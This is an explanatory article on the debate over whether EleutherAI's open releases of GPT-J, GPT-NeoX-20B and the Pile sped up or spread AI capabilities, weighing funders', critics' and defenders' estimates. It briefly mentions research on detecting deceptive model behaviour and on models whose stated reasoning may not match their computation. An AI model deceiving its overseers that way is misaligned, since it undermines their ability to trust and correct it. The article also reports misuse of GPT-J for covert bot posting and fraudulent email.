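# Criticism of EleutherAI for accelerating and spreading AI capabilities

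## Leahy, EleutherAI and the models they released, 2019 to 2022

EleutherAI is a research group that trains and releases language models. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord for volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had just described in a paper but declined to release. By early 2022 the volunteers had released a large training dataset and four language models, all free to download. The group became a non-profit institute in early 2023, and it now says its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times.

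The critics discussed here mostly do or fund alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many of EleutherAI's members cared about the same problem, so the dispute is largely between people who all fear advanced AI but disagree about how open models affect the danger. The critics argue that the releases made more capable AI arrive sooner and gave more people access to existing capabilities. Leahy's record is also part of the dispute. As a student, he announced that he would publish a model OpenAI had withheld, then changed his mind. He then led EleutherAI through its main releases and later co-founded Conjecture, a safety company with a strict policy of secrecy.

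### What a release hands over

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker, study its inner workings, or train it further on new text, which researchers call fine-tuning. Once thousands of people have copies, the maker cannot take them back. The files can be fairly small. The project page for GPT-J, EleutherAI's third model, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, offers a 9-gigabyte download for people who only want to run the model and a 61-gigabyte one that also holds the data needed to resume training.

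Training code is the program that produces a model's weights, and a dataset is the text the model learns from. Someone who has both but no weights must still pay for a training run, which for a large model means hundreds of specialised chips or weeks of waiting. But that person can choose the model's size. The weights of a 6-billion-parameter model give the recipient that model, plus whatever fine-tuning can add. Good data works just as well for a model thirty times larger, if the recipient has the hardware. So a group that never builds anything near the frontier (the most capable models in existence, released or not) can still help somebody who does.

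### The GPT-2 replica

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version and withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. It was trying to protect its lead time, which is how long one developer has a capability before others match it. In May OpenAI called this policy "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, smaller ones first, and assessing the effects at each step. It then released a model with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with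 selected partners.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, but predicted that somebody would probably put a copy online within a few months.

Leahy seemed to prove him right in under four. He was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding, and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (6 June 2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of his own money. The expensive part, the use of TPUs (chips designed for machine learning), was free through Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends them to researchers. Whenever Leahy ran short, he told the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He ended up with a cluster that he believed was more powerful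 than OpenAI's, and trained on it for about a week.

By the day of that post, he had published the training code, instructions for building the dataset and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. He promised to release the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In a much longer essay the same day, he defended his plan, arguing among other things that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online, and asked readers for counterarguments.

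On 13 June Leahy published a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would not release the model. An hour-long call with three OpenAI researchers had not persuaded him, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, had. The argument, which had little to do with GPT-2, was that somebody will someday build a model that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raises a safety concern. It also held that a field that punishes delay will race to the bottom. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, and he later called his decision mostly symbolic.

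It was more symbolic than he had first known, because the replica did not work well. In *Addendum* (2019), a short post published the same day, Leahy listed his errors. He had let training and test data mix, used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand, and taken his published samples from a version of the model only halfway through training. With OpenAI's help he ran a proper comparison. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in long passages, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and the replica 109.47. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. The record before GPT-2 had been 99. The replica also fell short of the pre-GPT-2 records on the two other tests.

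Leahy judged his model less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He did think someone might save computing power by starting from it. He also believed that he had found the flaws in his setup and that they would be easy to fix. But in the README of his *GPT2* code, as it stood after the decision, he warned users that he had been unable to match the original's performance and did not know why.

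The episode gives neither side strong evidence about lead time. Leahy had code close to the published description and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he still missed by a wide margin, so the paper alone was not enough to reproduce the capability. But replication was not especially hard. Before OpenAI had released its full model, two master's students with no experience in language modelling published their own replica, and in *OpenGPT-2* they argued that if they could do it, an overwhelming number of others could too. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) estimated that training a model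 of that class from scratch then cost about $20.

Leahy put his largest model online on 13 November 2019, eight days after OpenAI released its own. His release must have made almost no difference, since OpenAI's far better model was already available. If anything he did in 2019 mattered to other developers, it was more likely the code and the dataset instructions, which he had published in June and never withdrew.

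### EleutherAI and its sponsors

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and training data private rather than repeating the staged release. It sold access through a paid interface and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that EleutherAI had begun as "something of a joke", when he suggested on a machine-learning chat server that someone should copy GPT-3. The group first called itself LibreAI, then took a name from the Greek word for liberty. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Nobody was paid, there was no formal membership, and almost all discussion took place in public channels. The participants wanted a model as capable as GPT-3 that outsiders could use and examine, partly for safety research.

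At first the group relied on Google TPUs that Leahy could still use from his GPT-2 project. The allotment was generous, but the team estimated that training a model of GPT-3's size on it would take more than two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered its graphics processors. Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leading researchers, announced the terms to members in January 2021, and EleutherAI later reprinted them in a history of its first year. CoreWeave would supply the hardware to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", distil the model into a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side would pay the other.

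EleutherAI had planned to publish the weights anyway, but the deal obliged it to do so for its sponsor CoreWeave, which wanted a model its own customers could run. Google's motives were less clear. Jack Clark, one of the three OpenAI researchers who had spoken to Leahy in 2019, followed the project in his newsletter. In *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) found it "quite mysterious" that Google was paying for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it, and wondered whether the company wanted such models to spread. He gave EleutherAI credit for at least publishing its reasons, though he did not accept all of them.

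### The releases

| Date | Release | Size | Share of GPT-3's parameters | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The Pile (dataset) | 825 GiB of text | – | – |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | 0.7% and 1.5% | Google TPUs |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion parameters | 3% | Google TPUs |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion parameters | 11% | CoreWeave, 96 Nvidia A100 processors |

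EleutherAI started with the Pile because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset for training large language models, assembled from 22 collections that included filtered web pages, biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and a large number of books copied from a private file-sharing site. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did poorly on many parts of the dataset, particularly academic writing. Models of GPT-2's size that the group trained on the Pile did better than ones trained on ordinary web text.

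EleutherAI made the GPT-Neo models as a trial run, left them on its hard drives for months, and was surprised by their popularity. GPT-J took about five weeks to train, according to InfoQ (2021). A copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms shows that its makers released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. EleutherAI had hoped to deliver a full-size copy of GPT-3 by August 2021 but never did. By mid-2021 it had code that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of graphics processors delayed the hardware it needed. It produced the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B instead. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released the finished weights, the code, and snapshots of the model from every thousandth training step. The model could run on two high-end gaming cards, though fine-tuning it took considerably more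 hardware.

People often called these models "GPT-3-class", which was only loosely accurate. As the table shows, the largest had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and GPT-J about a thirtieth. The label is fairer as a comparison with the smaller versions of GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes and sold access to four of them. A year after the GPT-3 paper, GPT-J performed about as well as the one OpenAI called Curie, which Black and colleagues put at 6.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI never matched the largest and best-known version.

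Each of the models was nonetheless the largest of its kind that the public could download when it was released, except for an 11-billion-parameter model from 2020 that performed badly. Meanwhile, the gap between EleutherAI's models and the frontier grew. When EleutherAI was building the Pile, GPT-3 was the only language model with more than 20 billion parameters. By the time GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Black and colleagues counted nearly a dozen models more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, almost all of them closed to outsiders.

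### Acceleration and proliferation

Critics accuse these releases of acceleration and proliferation, two charges that are easily confused. Acceleration means making more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Proliferation means spreading an existing capability to more actors, whether or not the most advanced AI improves.

The release of GPT-J in June 2021 was a clear case of proliferation, though it did not improve on the best existing models. Before then, anyone who wanted a model as capable as Curie had to use OpenAI's interface and follow its rules. Afterwards, anyone could download one as a 9-gigabyte file, subject only to its licence. Clark took the release as a sign of a world in which "a proliferating set of actors" would each make their own decisions about how to develop and spread AI.

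The Pile is the better example of acceleration. The Israeli company AI21 Labs used it to train Jurassic-1, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, according to private correspondence between the model's developers and Black and colleagues. The ready-made dataset may have spared AI21 months of collecting and cleaning text, in which case a frontier model arrived earlier because of EleutherAI. But it had no such effect if the company would have gathered equally good data while waiting for hardware, and AI21's use of the Pile does not establish which happened. Black and colleagues accepted that their own release carried a risk of "potential acceleration of capabilities research" and judged the benefits to be greater.

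## The 2021 case for release and the objections to it

In June 2021, the month GPT-J came out, EleutherAI published its reasons for giving models away in a short blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Black and colleagues later cited Leahy as its author. People had often told EleutherAI that copying GPT-3 was dangerous. The group answered that it took AI safety extremely seriously, had discussed the risks at length, and was "by now quite certain" that releasing such a model would do more good than harm.

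The argument for release was roughly as follows. Some safety research needs large trained models, and researchers with little money could not get them. GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over the world, so models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened as soon as OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded organisations would soon have their own models whatever EleutherAI did, and OpenAI itself had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. Finally, withholding the models would not protect the public from machine-written propaganda, because it would be security through obscurity, a defence that works only as long as attackers stay ignorant.

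EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, if it somehow had one, because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of. A quadrillion is almost 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, so this limit gave no guidance about any model the group was likely to build. But it shows that EleutherAI was defending the release of a particular kind of model at a particular time, not openness in general. Black and colleagues took the same position in 2022, writing that their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances".

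### Did safety research need larger open models?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually requires access to the model's weights. EleutherAI also argued that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, such as few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The group thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing language models. If so, researchers could learn about it in advance by studying smaller models.

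Some alignment researchers thought GPT-2 was enough for this. Leahy recalled in 2022 that they told him the interesting properties probably existed in smaller models too, and challenged him to name three experiments he would do with a bigger one. He said he could have named three, but that this missed the point, which was to study the large models closely without knowing beforehand what he would find. He said most of what he knew came from building and running them. His argument is a fair description of exploratory science, but it justifies training a large model better than it justifies publishing one, because Leahy and his colleagues could have learned all of this without letting anyone else download the weights.

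Black and colleagues listed more specific research directions. One was to reverse-engineer how a model produces its answers, partly in the hope of detecting deceptive behaviour before it does harm. Another was to use what a language model has learned about human values as a training signal for other systems. Researchers could also get models to write out their reasoning in plain language, though the written reasoning may not match the real computation. They could prompt a model to imitate a character with goals, and test whether such characters avoid the power-seeking that theorists expect of ideal optimisers. Or they could use models as assistants in alignment research, which Black and colleagues conceded "risks accelerating capabilities research". Black and colleagues hoped that experiments on GPT-NeoX-20B would generalise to later systems, and nobody claimed that the model itself needed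 aligning.

The paper also cites seven works that earlier public releases had made possible. These works are good evidence that researchers use open models, but weaker evidence that they needed models larger than GPT-2. One of the seven, an interpretability post about the logit lens technique, dates from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any model.

Another result in the paper supports EleutherAI's case more strongly. Earlier researchers had tested GPT-3 on a large set of academic questions and concluded that giving a model worked examples did not improve its score. Black and colleagues found that examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models, which were also openly available. The earlier researchers had apparently mistaken a peculiarity of GPT-3 for a fact about the test. Discovering this required testing several large models, and GPT-3 was the only one of its kind that most outsiders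 could use.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, rejected Leahy's application for EleutherAI funding because the work "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research". The fund said it would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people. Oliver Habryka, one of its grantmakers, described the decision in an April 2023 email that he later published in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with a former Conjecture employee.

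Habryka added that Leahy then gave people around EleutherAI a different explanation, saying that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had turned the group down because it did not support alignment research at such an early theoretical stage. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy had never evaluated a grant to EleutherAI, although one of its employees had taken part in the fund's decision. Habryka is a critic, and he was writing to warn a colleague about Conjecture. Still, the fund's offer to support the same people for other work suggests that it objected to the project rather than to them.

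Leahy has responded to such complaints by saying that EleutherAI drew machine-learning researchers towards alignment. In 2022 he said that of five core members who changed jobs because of the group, four went into alignment. This benefit is hard to separate from the models, since the work of building them attracted people to the group.

### Was the harm already done?

EleutherAI did not measure the 99% figure or explain how to measure it. Black and colleagues used the same idea a year later when they argued that GPT-NeoX-20B would add little to capabilities research, because the leading developers already had better models and because the most important knowledge was that scaling up language models works at all. They cited the 2021 post and an essay by Leahy and Biderman for the claim about knowledge, so the paper is not independent support for it. They also added that many organisations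 had built their own large models within two years.

The 2021 post named six such efforts: Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. All had rich backers, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Huawei. They are good evidence that EleutherAI could not have kept large models away from large organisations. But they also weaken the 99% claim, because Nvidia announced Megatron-LM in 2019 and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in February 2020, both before the GPT-3 paper. If competitors were already scaling up, the paper probably did less of the damage than EleutherAI supposed.

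Leahy made a related argument in 2022 against the charge that EleutherAI had accelerated AI by drawing attention to large models. He called the charge hindsight bias. He said that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the significance of GPT-3 very quickly, and that only the alignment community had not.

That may be right about acceleration, but it does not address proliferation. The GPT-3 paper showed developers what to build, but it was of little use to people who could not pay for a training run. For them, the release of the weights is the event that matters, whether for harm or good. The percentage also does not settle whether a release is worthwhile, because 1% of the damage could still exceed the benefits if the total is large enough.

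EleutherAI tried to close this gap by arguing that almost anyone could train such a model. If volunteers working in their free time with donated computing power could build one, it wrote, "then just about anyone can". But in June 2021 its volunteers had not yet done so, and they never built one of GPT-3's size. Even the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B took 1,830 hours to train on 96 high-end processors, or about twenty years of work for a single processor, and a group without a sponsor to supply them could not have trained it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that CoreWeave lent EleutherAI the processors partly to test its hardware as it started a cloud business.

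OpenAI may well have led other rich companies by around six months, but its lead over everyone else was much longer. Even with free hardware, EleutherAI was still well short of GPT-3 about twenty months after the GPT-3 paper. Publishing weights shortens this longer lead, which the six-month estimate doesn't cover.

### Who would misuse the models?

The case for giving models to people who could not train their own depends on the claim that those people were not the dangerous ones. EleutherAI expected the damage from language models to be "heavy-tailed", with the most dangerous 1% of actors responsible for more than 99% of it. It argued that these actors would get the technology anyway, so it was better to let the rest of society study and use it too. Black and colleagues similarly thought companies and governments able to train large models were far more likely to cause large-scale harm than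 "a random individual".

EleutherAI is surely right about a random individual, but a public release also reaches the few people looking for such a tool. If a few extreme actors cause most of the harm, each additional recipient is another chance of reaching one of them. EleutherAI's conclusion follows only if nearly all of these actors are also rich. That is plausible for state propaganda but much less so for fraud or harassment, which do not require a government's budget. EleutherAI offered no evidence either way.

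EleutherAI's case was stronger on how much the models mattered. It argued that troll farms were already cheap and that social media companies' recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation. It compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with without banning. It also dismissed the restrictions on GPT-3 as close to security theatre, since selling access through an interface cost a company almost nothing. For models as weak as GPT-J, this was a reasonable bet.

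The comparison with security through obscurity is less convincing. Computer security experts object to secret designs because openness lets someone find a flaw and fix it. Here the flaw was the public's readiness to believe what it reads, and examining a language model would not have fixed that within a few months. A delay might have given platforms and readers time to adjust, which was the reason OpenAI had given for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

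Black and colleagues also thought it curious that opponents of release wanted to stop others from using language models while continuing to use them themselves, and did not believe anyone should take this position seriously. This criticism has some force against OpenAI, but many alignment researchers wanted the companies to slow down as well.

Writing about AI safety in 2022, Hobbhahn and Räuker placed that attitude at one end of a range, where all acceleration is considered bad until the safety questions have good answers. They did not adopt it themselves. They were concerned about "accidental acceleration", in which safety work speeds up AI as a side effect. A well-meaning group might improve on the best existing systems, share its methods only with people it trusts, and still prompt a company such as Nvidia to move faster by showing that something is feasible. From EleutherAI's claim that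 GPT-3 had done its damage by showing feasibility, they concluded that results at the frontier can be infohazards, true information that could cause harm if it spread. The claim that supported copying GPT-3 is therefore also an argument against a safety group going beyond it.

A member of EleutherAI replied that its models were far behind the frontier and so contributed very little to the development of general AI. The member also argued that there was a significant chance that any alignment research likely to work on such an AI would require large language models, and that in the best case somebody would use an open model to discover a technique that still worked on superhuman systems. Someone responding in the same discussion accepted that the models helped safety research, but pointed out that access could benefit unaligned researchers as well as aligned ones.

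Black and colleagues expected their release to have a "differential impact", helping mainly people with less money and infrastructure, because the leading companies already had stronger models. But people with less money are not necessarily working on safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker searched for research papers from 2021 and found 533 on safety, against at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning in general. They admitted that the search was crude. Even so, if the users of open models resembled the field as a whole, only one or two in a hundred were doing the safety research meant to justify the release, and EleutherAI's case would depend on their work being very valuable.

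### Could anyone have stopped the project?

According to a 2023 critique of Conjecture, Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, was among several safety researchers who privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. The critique only summarizes the warning.

EleutherAI's way of working gave him some reason to worry. Phang and colleagues describe its projects as entirely grassroots. A member becomes interested in a question or wants to create a model, tries a few experiments, and brings in volunteers and computing power as the project gains momentum. This is a good way to start projects, but no one is clearly responsible for deciding whether to stop them.

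A man who had interviewed Leahy in 2022 made a similar point in the group's defence. He wrote that nobody had expected thousands of people to join, and asked whether the leaders, after volunteers had worked for months on an open copy of GPT-3, were supposed to delete the server or tell everyone that the model would stay private after all. Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replied that this eloquently described a general dynamic that can contribute to human-caused existential risks.

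Five months before EleutherAI publicly argued for releasing the weights, its agreement with CoreWeave already bound it to publish them. If EleutherAI had reconsidered the risks and decided against release, it would have had to break its word to the sponsor it depended on. The argument may still be sound, but the group's certainty is weaker evidence for it than it would have been before the deal.

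Leahy has said that EleutherAI could keep secrets. By his account, it made at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and deliberately withheld them. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering; the group published it later. This partly answers Hendrycks. But keeping quiet about an idea that a few members have had is easier than cancelling the public project that everybody joined to work on.

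### Access without the weights

Structured access gave EleutherAI's critics an option between full release and total secrecy. It lets people use a model through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. OpenAI's paid service for GPT-3 was an early example. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied this service and the staged release of GPT-2, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. He regards both as departures from a strong norm of sharing code and models so that other researchers can check and build on the work. As a result of this norm, AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", as objects of science and not as hazardous machines.

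Some of the research that Black and colleagues had in mind could have been done through an interface, because getting a model to write out its reasoning, imitate a character or help with alignment papers mostly requires sending it text and reading the replies. Free or subsidised accounts for researchers would have removed the main obstacle, which was money. Black and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-3 with worked examples and had to use figures from an earlier paper.

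They would still have left companies in control of researchers' accounts. Biderman told the US Senate that companies censor research into their models' limitations and regularly suspend the accounts of people who attempt it. Companies have an obvious interest in discouraging embarrassing findings. A university or public body could in principle run the interface instead, but it would need a model to offer through it.

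EleutherAI's case for release is strongest for research that requires access to a model's internals or training data. Interpretability researchers have to see the calculations inside the model, so an interface that returns only text is nearly useless to them. Some questions also require the training data. Other researchers had found that GPT-J was better at sums that appeared more often in the Pile. Black and colleagues suspected the same of GPT-3 but could not check without OpenAI's data.

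Staged release would have been a more practical compromise. EleutherAI released its models in order of size, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but the timing depended largely on hardware, and the group did not wait to assess one model before releasing the next. It could have given the weights to vetted researchers first and published them some months later. The 2023 critique of Conjecture called EleutherAI's failure to make even a gesture of this kind an unforced error. Vetting would have been a burden for volunteers and might have excluded the unaffiliated researchers EleutherAI most wanted to help. A delay would also have been harder to justify to CoreWeave, but research meant for AI systems that did not yet exist could have waited a few months.

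## How much the releases sped up or spread AI capabilities

Whether a few months' delay would have achieved anything depends on what other developers were doing. Any estimate of the releases' effect involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The dates of other models are the firmest evidence.

### What other developers had

Two of the six efforts that EleutherAI listed in June 2021 were only weeks old. In April, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 Huawei processors. On 25 May, the South Korean internet company NAVER announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean model with 204 billion. Both came before GPT-J and had more than thirty times as many parameters.

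Neither the Chinese model nor NAVER's Korean one seems to have needed EleutherAI's help. The Pile was already out, but its text is mostly English. Zeng and colleagues filtered 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and trained on it with Huawei's own software. NAVER had been running its supercomputer since October 2020, and 97% of its training text was Korean.

The parameter counts make both models look closer to GPT-3 than they probably were. PanGu-α used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation, according to Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of these models for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. The technical paper on HyperCLOVA, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), describes a version with 82 billion parameters, well under half the announced size. The public could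 not download either model that spring, and Zeng and colleagues were still deciding how to give outsiders access.

DeepMind's Gopher is better evidence about OpenAI's lead. It outperformed GPT-3 and finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and before EleutherAI had released any model. EleutherAI's figure of about six months was therefore nearly right for the strongest competitor, though EleutherAI could not have known that when it made the argument, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021.

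| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Paid interface, soon after the paper |
| December 2020 | Gopher (end of training) | DeepMind | 280 billion | None |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion | None yet |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | NAVER | 204 billion | Through NAVER's own services |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Free download |
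| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Interface |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Free download |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Weights for approved researchers |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | 176 billion | Free download |

How much sooner the releases gave people access to weights depends on when the next free model of similar size came out. Meta's FairSeq models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, became available around the end of 2021, and in May 2022 Meta put versions of OPT with up to 30 billion parameters online. If Meta would have released these models even without EleutherAI's releases, GPT-J gave the public a model of its size about six months early, and GPT-NeoX-20B about three months early.

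### Cottier's estimates

Cottier's Rethink Priorities study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed attempt to explain what sped up the spread of GPT-3's capabilities. He compiled a database on nine models, including GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and questioned some of the people involved, among them Leahy, Black and Biderman. He then gave his best guesses, usually with a range that he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. These are one researcher's judgements, and he said he was highly uncertain about the effect of any single decision to publish.

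Rethink Priorities found that a lack of computing power had held other developers back most, followed by a lack of people experienced in training large models. Publicity about GPT-3 had helped them most, then donated computing power, then free software for large training runs. Much of that software came from Nvidia and Microsoft, and EleutherAI was one of its users.

Cottier thought the leading companies had little to gain from EleutherAI's releases. He was 90% confident that training code published long after the original model, as with GPT-NeoX-20B, would speed up a top developer's future models by at most a month, because those developers already had equivalent private code. He thought less experienced teams had more to gain, estimating that if OpenAI had published its code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months), but Meta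 would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks).

For open weights, Cottier estimated that wider access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on particular applications by half a month (zero to two months), as more people tried out prompts and fine-tuning. He expected no significant effect on the basic abilities that models gain from more data and computing power. He did not give a figure for EleutherAI's models, which were weaker but came out earlier.

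Meta also used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved the company more than a week, but he was unsure, because free data can cause more trouble than it is worth. He estimated that the lack of a ready-made dataset had delayed EleutherAI by four weeks, with a range of one to ten. A start-up like AI21 may have saved more time than Meta, but still only weeks.

Small savings from separate releases can add up. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" to describe how published datasets, tools and smaller models together help developers reproduce a model that its maker has kept closed. He did not think data had been a serious bottleneck, but he still recommended that developers stop publishing large new datasets. This is a criticism of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, more than of its model, GPT-J.

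Cottier's figures can also be used to check EleutherAI's claim that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months (one to eighteen months). EleutherAI was therefore right that GPT-3 mattered far more than EleutherAI's own releases. But if those six months were 99% of the total acceleration, everything other developers published afterwards would have added less than two days. The timing in EleutherAI's claim is also doubtful. Public excitement rose sharply only after people began posting examples of what they had done with OpenAI's interface, so the paper was not solely responsible.

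On the spread of capabilities, Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a model like GPT-3 once they had the weights. Training one was much harder. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind from the first two years came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body. This contradicts EleutherAI's claim that just about anyone could build one, and it suggests that people who receive free weights gain a lot. By his estimate, someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words for about $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's interface, but would also need considerable technical skill.

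The study identified OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, as the first successful replication of GPT-3. Cottier later wrote that he probably would not count OPT-175B as a success if he were starting again. In that case, OpenAI's lead over anyone trying to copy GPT-3 directly lasted even longer.

### An estimate measured in GPT-3 papers

The man who interviewed Leahy in 2022, and who later defended the group, tried to weigh acceleration against benefits to safety, which Cottier did not. He estimated eight effects, using the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit, so −1 means that much harm and +1 means an equally large benefit. For each effect, he gave a range that he considered 80% likely to contain the true value.

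| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Future open models built with its infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Releases and scaling** | **−1.9** | **−0.025** |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
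| Interesting alignment researchers in present-day AI methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Building the alignment field** | **0.9** | **3.3** |
| **All eight** | **−1** | **3.275** |

He added up the low ends and the high ends, got a range from −1 to 3.275, and concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm. He did not calculate subtotals, but the four items on releases and scaling are negative even at their most favourable, so the case for a positive total depends entirely on EleutherAI having drawn people into alignment research and taught them about large models.

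That makes it a weak defence of publishing the weights, since some of these people might have joined to work on a model that stayed private. The four items also overlap, because a researcher who became interested in alignment through conversations on the server could count towards two of them. The value of the career changes depends on what those people did next, and some of them set up Conjecture.

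Adding up the low ends and the high ends to get a range for the total is also wrong, as the interviewer acknowledged. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below the low end, and all eight values are very unlikely to be that low at once unless they rise and fall together. The sum of the low ends is therefore far too pessimistic, and the sum of the high ends is too optimistic for the same reason. If the eight errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 80% range would be about 0.3 to 2.0 for the total and about −1.5 to −0.4 for the four release and scaling items. The corrected ranges make EleutherAI look better overall but make its releases look worse. Correcting the arithmetic doesn't fix any errors in the guesses themselves, and nobody has measured any of the eight values.

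Even so, these numbers come from a sympathetic observer, and they are hard to reconcile with the 99% claim. If the GPT-3 paper caused 99% of the damage, everything else combined comes to about 0.01 on this scale. The interviewer put the harm from the Pile alone at ten to forty times that.

### Services, misuse and Stability AI

CoreWeave got the product it had wanted from its deal with EleutherAI and sold access to the group's models through a service called GooseAI. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, built its early models on GPT-Neo and GPT-J. When EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it held back the public download for seven days to thank the donors of its computing power, so it was evidently able to delay a release when it had a reason to.

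The best-known misuse of GPT-J in its first year was GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. He then used bots running the model to post thousands of messages there without telling the other users. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads but could not recall existing copies. The direct harm was probably small, since the board was already full of such messages. But a company that controlled access to GPT-J could have refused to train it on such text or closed his account.

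WormGPT is a more serious case. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling this chatbot to criminals as an alternative to ChatGPT without ChatGPT's restrictions. SlashNext found that it could write a persuasive fraudulent email. The seller said it was based on GPT-J, which is plausible, though sellers on criminal forums are not reliable sources. Meta's more capable LLaMA models were also circulating by then, so withdrawing GPT-J would probably not have stopped the project.

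Still, WormGPT is relevant to EleutherAI's claim that the most dangerous actors would get the technology anyway, because its seller apparently used a free model instead of training one from scratch. Two cases are weak evidence of how common such misuse was, and neither shows that GPT-J caused large-scale harm.

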